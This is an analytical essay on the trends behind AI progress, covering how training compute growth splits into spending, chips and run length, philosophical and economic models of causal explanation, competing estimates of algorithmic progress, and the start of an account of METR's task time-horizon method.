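The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed achieved and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated how fast these four factors have grown since 2018 for the largest models. It left the achieved fraction out of its main calculation because that fraction rose by only about 10% a year and few companies reported it.

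The growth can also be broken down by cost, but chips remain useful after a run, so only part of their price should be charged to it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charged each run for the value its hardware lost during the run. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value a year as better ones appear. On this basis, the hardware and electricity for GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. They found that the amortised cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

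A run that lasts twice as long uses up twice as much of the hardware's value, so amortised cost already includes run length. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in run length would count run length twice. Epoch AI now reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If that figure is amortised in the same way, dividing it by the 1.4-fold yearly growth in run length since 2020 leaves 2.5-fold yearly growth in the value of the hardware in use at any one time.

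| Accounting | Factor | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| By cost | Value of hardware in use at one time | 2.5-fold |
| By cost | Computing performance per dollar | 1.49-fold |
| By cost | Length of run | 1.4-fold |
| By equipment | Number of chips | 1.69-fold |
| By equipment | Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold |
| By equipment | Length of run | 1.53-fold |

The three cost factors multiply to 5.2, close to the measured rate of 5. The agreement is partly luck, because the factors come from different models and periods. When Cottier and colleagues divided cost growth by run-length growth, they found that hardware value grew twofold, but a direct estimate from purchase prices gave 2.5-fold. The equipment factors multiply to 3.6, while Epoch AI measured 4.2-fold growth over that period. These figures also differ because each estimate uses a different set of models.

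Performance per dollar has also risen very unevenly. Epoch AI found that it grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Some of the average growth comes from prices rather than engineering. Google and Amazon get their own chips at close to the cost of making them, while other buyers pay Nvidia's profit margin. If Google's chips made up a larger share of the total, measured performance per dollar would rise even if no chip improved.

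### Why the accounting is not a causal explanation

The equation behind the equipment figures is true by definition. It would hold even if compute had shrunk, so it can't explain why compute grew. The cost figures show that most of the growth came from spending, but not why anyone spent the money.

The factors also affect each other. If performance per dollar had stayed flat, compute might not have grown 3.4-fold a year (5 divided by 1.49). Companies might have spent more to make up the difference, or less because each dollar bought a smaller improvement. Woodward's test of an intervention requires knowing how fast compute would have grown in that case, which the table does not show.

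A factor's share of the cost is also a poor guide to its causal importance. A company can't train a model without electricity, but Cottier and colleagues found that energy accounted for only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

For the length of runs, there is at least a partial mechanism. Suppose a company has a fixed hardware budget and a fixed release date. If it starts training earlier, its chips run for longer, but it has to use older chips and older methods. Let *G* be the yearly improvement from better chips and methods together, and *T* the length of the run in years. The useful computation is then proportional to

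*T · G⁻ᵀ*

The first factor rises with *T* and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

*T = 1 / ln G*

Epoch AI assumes that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and methods threefold, so *G* is about 4.05 and *T* is 8.6 months. It expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

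Unlike the table, this account predicts what would change the limit on run length. If methods improved sixfold a year, for example, the best length would fall below six months. But companies could respond by training on more chips at once, as Epoch AI points out, so a limit on run length need not slow the overall trend. How many chips they would buy depends on their money, their rivals and the supply of chips.

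### Structural explanation

Philosophers have argued that explaining some events requires describing the system in which they happen, as well as the steps that led to them. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel imagined a teacher who decides in advance that exactly one student will get an A. Mary writes the best paper and gets it. The quality of her paper explains why she got the A and her classmates did not, but the teacher's rule explains why there was only one A, since there would have been only one even if everyone had written brilliantly.

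Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed a related idea called program explanation around 1990. In their example, water boils in a closed glass flask and the flask cracks. One molecule hits the glass hard enough to break it, but if that molecule had missed, another would almost certainly have done the same. The temperature of the water therefore explains the crack without pushing on the glass. They compared the temperature to a computer program, which ensures a result that the machine's electrical parts produce.

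Sally Haslanger applied structural explanation to social life in *What is a (social) structural explanation?* (2016). One of her examples is a couple, Lisa and Larry, who have similar abilities and treat each other as equals. They have a child and can't afford childcare. Because women in their society earn less than men, it makes sense for Lisa rather than Larry to quit work. Lisa has her own reasons, but couples with different personalities make the same choice because they face the same wages and childcare costs. Haslanger explains the pattern by the positions people occupy and the options those positions leave open.

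#### What any one laboratory can do

Customers can move to a rival with a better model, and larger training runs have usually produced better models, so an AI company that stops expanding its training runs risks losing revenue. Investors fund expansion because they expect a return, and they can move their money to a company that looks more promising. The supply of chips and electricity limits how fast the industry as a whole can grow. Executives still decide how many chips to order, but these constraints make some decisions very costly.

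Several observations fit this explanation. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the compute used for the largest models had grown about fivefold a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sevenfold at Meta. The similarity is only moderate evidence, because the uncertainty intervals were wide and the sample would have excluded companies that failed to keep up. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record passed between sites belonging to Google, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, sometimes after only a few weeks.

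In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for its own models, and part of a second site. The chips kept doing AI work after xAI gave them up, because another company wanted them. This resembles Jackson and Pettit's example of boiling water cracking a flask, in which another molecule would have broken the glass if the first had not.

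#### Predictions

A list of company decisions records who bought what, but it can't be used to infer what would have happened if one company had decided differently. The structural explanation implies that if a single company cut its orders while chips were scarce, its rivals would buy most of the chips it gave up, and total compute would change little. A shortage that affects every company, such as one of memory chips, should slow the growth of total compute much more.

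It also predicts where companies will put their compute. They compete on the quality of their products, and more training compute is only one way to improve them. When post-training offered a greater improvement for the money, OpenAI chose it. Epoch AI argues that competition also limited how long OpenAI could wait, because Anthropic's models were beating its models at coding. So competition, which usually makes training runs larger, may have made this one smaller.

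That argument also shows how easily a structural explanation could fit any outcome. Such an explanation predicts nothing if rapid growth counts as evidence of competition, slow growth as evidence of scarcity, and a smaller model as evidence of pressure to release something quickly.

Testing the explanation requires measuring the constraints separately from the trend and stating beforehand what effect each would have. If growth slows because chips are scarce, the price of renting them should rise, whereas it should fall if companies no longer expect larger models to be profitable. Epoch AI reported that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% by May 2026, which is evidence of scarcity. If a company withdrew and its chips stood idle while rivals had plenty of money, that would be evidence against the explanation.

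Epoch AI has also made a testable structural forecast. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute can grow faster than the world total for a while as they take a larger share, but once they have most of the chips, its growth must slow towards that of the total. Growth may have slowed for similar reasons before. Epoch AI suggests, without being confident, that it slowed around 2018 because experiments had previously used only a small part of the compute available. Compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest AI models of other types, and it grew considerably faster before then. Both explanations were made after the slowdowns had happened, so the coming years will provide a better test.

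### Two causes of the same falling cost

A steady rate over time may also result from a process that does not depend directly on time. The cost of technology is a well-studied example.

In 1936, the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law generalises this. If *x* is cumulative production, meaning all the units ever made, then the cost of a unit is

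*cost = a · x^(−w)*

For a 20% fall with each doubling, 2^(−*w*) must equal 0.8, so *w* is about 0.32. Moore's law, as technology researchers use the term, is that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Gordon Moore's original observation in 1965 was about the number of components on a chip, which he expected to keep doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling period to two years.

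In 1979, Devendra Sahal pointed out that Wright's law produces Moore's law if production grows exponentially. Let yearly production be *q₀ · e^(gt)*. Adding up all production until time *t* gives

*x = (q₀/g) · e^(gt)*

so cumulative production grows at the same rate as yearly production. Substituting this into Wright's law gives

*cost = a · (q₀/g)^(−w) · e^(−wgt)*

Everything before the last factor is constant, so cost falls exponentially with time at the rate *w · g*. If each doubling reduces cost by 20%, production growth of 40% a year lowers cost by about 10% a year, since 1.4^(−0.32) is 0.90. Growth of 10% a year lowers it by about 3%.

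While production grows at a steady rate, Wright's law and Moore's law both predict a straight line on a chart of cost against date with a logarithmic cost axis. Under Wright's law, the slope depends on both how much producers learn from experience and how fast they expand, and the chart can't separate the two. The laws' predictions differ once production stops growing. After long growth at 40% a year, cumulative production equals about three years of current output. If output then stayed level, Wright's law would predict a 20% fall in cost over the next three years and another 20% over the following six. Moore's law would predict a fall of about 10% every year, as before.

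In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used hindcasts like those of Farmer and Lafond to test Moore's law, Wright's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts than Moore's. The difference was small for the reason Sahal had given. Production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially, so the two laws made almost the same predictions.

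Even a perfect fit to Wright's law would not show that production lowers cost, because lower costs also attract buyers and so raise production. To separate the two effects, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered equipment because of military need rather than falling prices. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to growing experience and to progress that would have happened anyway.

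The effects of training compute are also hard to separate from those of spending, staff numbers and the quality of training methods, because all four have grown together for years. More years of the same growth would not help much. Researchers learn more from cases where these factors did not grow together, such as GPT-5.

### The Lucas critique

A change of policy can separate two quantities that used to move together, but it can also change the relation that researchers hoped to use. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists thought that governments could accept more inflation to get more jobs. But the relation depended partly on what people expected. Once workers and companies expected high inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and much of the benefit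 to employment disappeared. In the 1970s, many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

Lucas concluded that a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. He recommended modelling what stays the same, such as people's preferences and available technology, and using that to work out how people would act under the new policy.

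The trend in training compute is open to this criticism. Suppose a government strictly regulated models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Past data might not predict when each company would cross the threshold, because companies previously had no such reason to limit training compute. To stay below it, they might put more compute into experiments or train a smaller model on text written by a larger one. Growth in recorded training compute could then slow while total spending continued to grow. The power law for loss is less open to the criticism because a neural network doesn't form expectations about policy, although developers may change the training recipe to which the law applies.

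#### Moore's law as a target

Expectations can keep a trend going, as they did with computer chips. Making a new generation of chips requires new machines, chemicals and design software from many companies, and none of them gains much by being ready years before the others. From the 1990s, the American chip industry published roadmaps that set out what each future generation would need and when. An international version followed and ran until 2016.

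The roadmaps were based on continued progress in line with Moore's law. A supplier that expected everyone else to meet the schedule had good reason to meet it too, so the forecast was partly self-fulfilling. If enough companies had stopped believing in the schedule, investment could have fallen and progress slowed without any change in physics. But companies could still only build chips that were physically possible.

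#### The end of Dennard scaling

One of those limits concerned heat. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed why smaller transistors could run faster without making chips hotter. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

*C · V² · f*

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the number of switches per second. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor *k*, they can also divide *C* and *V* by *k* and multiply *f* by *k*. Power per transistor then falls by *k*². Since *k*² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the power used per square centimetre stays constant.

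This stopped working in the mid-2000s. At very low voltages, transistors leak too much current when switched off, so engineers could no longer reduce the voltage in step with size. With *V* fixed and *f* still rising by *k*, power per transistor stays the same and power per square centimetre rises by *k*². *k* was about 1.4 in a typical generation, so power per square centimetre would have doubled with each one. Manufacturers largely stopped raising switching speeds and put several processors on each chip instead.

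The number of transistors kept growing for years afterwards, so a chart of transistor counts would have shown no sharp break, even though one of the main reasons for faster computers had disappeared. Programs that could use only one processor at a time gained much less from new chips than before. Neural networks were less affected because their calculations divide easily among many processors, but the extra processors still need electricity.

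### Limits on money, chips and power

Recent estimates from Epoch AI bear on whether the conditions for fivefold growth can last. On its dashboard, Epoch describes the trends as apparently set to continue until 2030. It is less optimistic in its May 2026 analysis of the leading laboratories, where it calls the scaling of compute "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, would spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, five of them were on course for their capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing it. Even so, a case study in August concluded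 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for Anthropic, whose spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

Chip production is growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the main bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, rather than the processors themselves. Training also competes for chips with customers who want to use existing models, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that their demand appears to be growing much faster than supply.

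If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest training runs get 1.4 times longer each year, training compute grows 3.5-fold a year. For it to grow fivefold, those runs must also use a share of the stock that rises by about 43% a year. Neither the length of runs nor that share can rise indefinitely. If both stopped rising, training compute would grow no faster than the stock.

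Faster production could close the gap, but if performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold annually for chip capacity to grow fourfold. Spending that started at $1 trillion in 2027 would exceed $7 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of the present output of the United States economy. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

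Electricity and construction add delays. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's use. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company expects more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. A one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion and takes around two years to build and equip, so companies must commit money in 2026 to have the capacity in 2028.

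Projects already under way give some idea of the near future. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion is then the largest site, the computing power of the largest site will have grown slightly more than twofold a year from November 2026, compared with 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. This suggests slower growth, but it doesn't limit the size of a training run, because developers may announce larger sites or spread a run across several.

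## What do estimates of algorithmic progress measure?

AI models improve partly because developers train them with more compute and partly because they get more out of each unit of compute. Researchers usually call the second algorithmic progress and measure it as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a test score that took 9 × 10²³ FLOP one year takes 3 × 10²³ the next, algorithmic progress was threefold. Forecasters often multiply this rate by the growth of physical compute to get the growth of "effective compute". If physical compute grew fivefold over the same year, effective compute would grow 15-fold.

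The term "algorithmic progress" is somewhat misleading, because better training data also reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore uses "software progress" instead, and suggests that better data may account for most of it.

### Progress as a residual

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to measure technical progress. In *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), Robert Solow related a country's output *Y* to its capital *K* and labour *L*:

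*Y = A · Kˢ · L¹⁻ˢ*

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and *A* stands for everything else that affects output. Nobody can measure *A* directly, so Solow found its growth by subtraction:

*growth of A = growth of Y − s · growth of K − (1 − s) · growth of L*

Robert Solow attributed about seven-eighths of the rise in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949 to *A*, the part not explained by growth in capital per hour of work. This remainder became known as the Solow residual. It includes new technology, but also better schooling, better management and errors in the data. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similarly large remainder in 1956, called it a "measure of our ignorance".

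Most estimates of algorithmic progress are residuals too. The subtraction is easiest to see in the work of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, *S*. They related it to training compute *C* by

*S = k · ln C + b*

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the part of the score that compute does not account for. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. They then calculated *b* for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. Dividing by *k* converts this gain into compute, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year.

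The score of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year. If their compute grew 4.5-fold a year, compute would account for 0.168 × ln 4.5, or 0.25, of that rise and leave 0.30 for algorithms. An error in *k*, here 0.168, affects both this subtraction and the conversion of the remainder back into compute. With the value of 0.12 from the Llama 3.1 family, compute would account for only 0.18, and the remaining 0.37 would be equivalent to a 22-fold increase in compute a year. With Llama 2's value of 0.20, algorithmic progress for the same frontier models would be equivalent to an increase of about 3.5-fold a year.

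### Three estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the most widely used estimate. They collected results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula that includes the date. In place of the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*, it has

*N · e^(p(t − t₀))* and *D · e^(q(t − t₀))*

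where *t* is the publication date, *t₀* is a reference date, and *p* and *q* are rates of improvement. A newer model therefore behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it really has. Because compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, the compute needed for a given loss falls at the rate *p* + *q*. It halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is progress of 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

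This method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill has pointed out that this can bias the result. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their methods to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If developers use extra compute to make up for poor methods, the fit overestimates it. Epoch AI reports that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The newsletter's writer, a co-author of the 2024 paper, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

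The third estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis finds the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall a year. An average that gives more weight to scores with more data gives about 60-fold.

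| Estimate | Measure of performance | Models compared | Progress a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark score | The most capable models at each date, without distilled ones | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Average of ten benchmarks | The cheapest models to reach each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

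MIRI's range is the author's 80% interval for progress over the following year, around a best guess of 20-fold.

#### Differences of definition

Much of the gap between MIRI's figure and the others comes from what each method counts. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training. MIRI's benchmark scores also reflect post-training, and the analysis uses each reasoning model at the setting with the most compute before answering. The compute figures generally leave out post-training and the compute used to answer. A developer who moves compute from pre-training to either of these will therefore appear to have made algorithmic progress.

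Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, has a similar effect. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Excluding it is reasonable for estimating how soon other developers will match a new model, because the teacher already exists, but not for estimating how fast the best model can improve, because there is no better model to learn from.

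Catch-up can also look fast when the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the scores in MIRI's analysis, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with an estimated tenth of the compute or less, although algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. According to MIRI's full post, removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1's largest model lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold, so these two models do not explain the high rates.

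The estimate also depends on which models define the frontier. When Ho, Denain and colleagues followed the models with the highest *b* at each date instead of the most capable models, their estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold.

#### Differences of data

Other differences come from having too few models with known compute. The sixfold estimate depends on only 12 Llama models, and its value ranges from fourfold to 20-fold depending on which family supplies *k*. MIRI's 16-fold and 60-fold are two summaries of the same lines. Individual lines, some with only two or three points, range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year.

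Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried a method much like MIRI's. According to MIRI's post, they got a median of about tenfold, with a range of twofold to 400-fold, and considered the method unreliable. So even with a similar definition, the choice of models and scores changes the estimate. The gap between 2.8-fold and sixfold is small by comparison, and the two ranges overlap so widely that we don't need a difference in definition or a recent acceleration to explain it.

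The MIRI post predicts that by 29 September 2026 a model will score 65 on the index using about a twentieth of the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with an 80% interval from a half to a two-hundredth. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. A fair check needs the 2025 version of the index, since its publisher sometimes changes the benchmarks.

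Epoch AI guesses that algorithmic progress, counting post-training compute, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that progress is fast, but not that any particular rate is right. Even if they knew the exact rate, they couldn't tell from it which changes caused the progress.

### Looking inside the residual

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to determine by experiment how much algorithmic progress they could attribute to particular inventions. They started from the 2024 estimate, which implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

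They first ran ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system and measure the loss in performance. They trained small Transformers with older and newer versions of components such as the activation function, the normalisation layers and the optimiser. Most of the newer versions saved less than half the compute. They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the measured improvement with all the changes together was only 7.9-fold. Some of the changes evidently have overlapping effects, so combining them adds little to the gain from one alone.

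Published estimates for the untested changes are twofold for mixture-of-experts models, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Including these brings the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

#### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and modern Transformers at a range of sizes. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they found that the remaining loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match it at a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much at a lower loss. A Transformer with its newer components replaced by those of 2017 had a similar exponent to the modern one, 0.089, so the newer components seem to reduce the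 compute needed by roughly the same factor at every scale.

They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers increases efficiency 352-fold. Dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, instead of as Kaplan and colleagues had, increases it a further 3.7-fold. The remaining improvements contribute a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

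The 3,360-fold gain is 15% of 22,000-fold, but gains that multiply are better compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, 3,360-fold is about four-fifths of the way to 22,000-fold, and a further factor of 6.5 would close the gap. The two changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of the recovered gain, also measured logarithmically.

#### How firm is the result?

The ablations are interventions in Woodward's sense, since the researchers change one component and retrain the network. They identify specific causes, which a residual does not. But they do not explain why Transformers have the larger exponent, and the large totals come from extrapolation. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 compute figure is about 65,000 times higher.

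Over that distance, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. On a logarithmic scale, those are about 60% and slightly over 100% of the 22,000-fold gain. They also acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap, because researchers have spent far more effort learning to scale Transformers.

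The 3.7-fold gain from dividing compute better was calculated, not measured. The calculation assumes that developers switched from one recipe to the other, which is uncertain for many models. It also uses the rounded constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a gain of about 2.4-fold, which would lower the total to about 2,200-fold. This change is small compared with the uncertainty about the exponents.

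Better data could explain some of the remaining gap. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would imply a millionfold gain between them. Epoch AI observes that their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Developers have meanwhile replaced raw web pages with filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Gundlach and colleagues allow for only a threefold gain from data, because most of the older web datasets are within a factor of three of each other. Both could be right, since text aimed at particular tasks may raise benchmark scores much more than it lowers loss on ordinary text. Epoch AI also thinks data explains recent gains better than scale does, because abilities improved in the past year without much growth in training compute.

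### Progress without a new idea

A simple example shows how growing compute can look like a series of inventions. Suppose an old architecture's excess loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05 and a new one's at 0.06, and that the two are equally good at compute *C₀*. To match the new architecture trained with compute *C*, the old one needs compute *C′* such that

*(C′/C₀)^0.05 = (C/C₀)^0.06*

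Raising both sides to the power 20 gives *C′/C₀ = (C/C₀)^1.2*. The new architecture's advantage is *C′/C*, which is

*(C/C₀)^0.2*

At *C₀* the advantage is 1, so a test at that scale would show no benefit from switching. At a million times *C₀* it is 10^1.2, or about 16. If developers increase compute 4.5-fold a year, the advantage grows by a factor of 4.5^0.2, or 1.35, each year. A researcher who compares each year's best model with the old architecture will report steady algorithmic progress of 35% a year, although the only invention came at the start.

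The measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The same series has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers, so it shows no progress against that baseline. This second result assumes that the benefit of mixture-of-experts models does not depend on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies in which the benefit does vary with scale, with estimates of sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP.

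Solow's formula has the same weakness. It treats technology as a multiplier that raises output by the same proportion whatever the amounts of capital and labour. If a new machine is useful only in a large factory, its benefit depends on how much capital there is, and growth can't be cleanly divided between technology and capital by subtraction. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues examined the equivalent problem by testing formulas in which the exponents changed. These predicted held-out results almost as well as the formula they chose, so they could not tell from their data whether new methods shift the loss curve or make it steeper.

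### If compute stops growing

The difference matters most for forecasts in which compute stays fixed. Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain along the historical path of rising compute with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At constant compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain still comes from the Transformer.

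This affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP, and its drafters worry that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. Forethought argues that if much of that fall happened only because training runs grew, a cap would remain effective for longer and there would be less need to restrict research as well. Distillation weakens this argument, since developers below the cap could still use larger existing models to train their own.

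A second debate concerns AI systems that do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses "software intelligence explosion" for accelerating progress driven by better software alone, with no need for more chips. Whether this could happen depends in many models on a ratio called *r*:

*r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort*

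Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run roughly twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, so each round of improvement produces a larger one. If *r* is below 1, the rounds get smaller and progress slows. Epoch AI describes existing estimates of *r* as very uncertain and falling on both sides of 1.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that an explosion is less likely if the most important advances need a lot of compute to show their benefit. In the past, developers found an algorithm and then applied it in ever larger training runs, which increased its measured benefit. With a fixed stock of chips, they could not keep enlarging their training runs, so estimates of *r* based on past rates would be too high.

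Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks the effect is probably small. He argues that the size of the effect depends on how AI companies measure their progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, and reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of growing compute, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

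The correction is modest because the company compares its methods with the previous year's, so only one year's growth in compute can inflate the result. Any advantage that both years' methods share, such as the Transformer's over the LSTM, cancels out. If the company compared its methods with those of 2012, a decade of growth in compute could inflate the result.

Davidson's conclusion therefore applies to figures that companies calculate in this way, and he is guessing that they do. It gives less support to values of *r* based on the published threefold rate, which comes from models spread over 11 years. Even his small correction, from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, could matter near the threshold. It lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, which would reduce an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9 but leave an *r* of 2 at about 1.5.

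Retraining at the old scale also doesn't show which algorithms researchers would have found without larger experiments. Some algorithms may look useless until a training run is big enough, as the new architecture does at *C₀* in the example above. But researchers with fixed compute would look for methods that work well at that scale, and might find some that today's developers overlook. Davidson asks companies to publish their gains at constant compute, which would replace his guess about the size of the correction with a measurement.

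## What do the curves for task length and overall capability show?

Two widely cited charts plot the ability of AI models against their release dates. One, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, shows the length of task that AI agents can complete. The other shows Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of benchmarks. Both lines became steeper in 2024, and researchers disagree about why and about how long the faster growth will last.

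### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, devised the method for their 2025 paper. It has six steps:

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. They range from questions that take seconds to projects that take many hours.
2. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR combines the times of the successful attempts into a geometric mean, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would.
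3. An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools, attempts each task several times. The original study used about eight attempts, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR now uses six.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each human task length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.
6. METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic axis and fits a straight line.

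The curve in the fourth step is a logistic curve. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* the human time in minutes, then

*ln[p/(1 − p)] = α − β · log₂ t*

where METR estimates *α* and *β* separately for each agent. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). The value of *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

For example, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These values imply that *β* is about 0.4, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. On this curve, the model has a 92% chance of succeeding at a four-minute task and a 43% chance at an eight-hour task.

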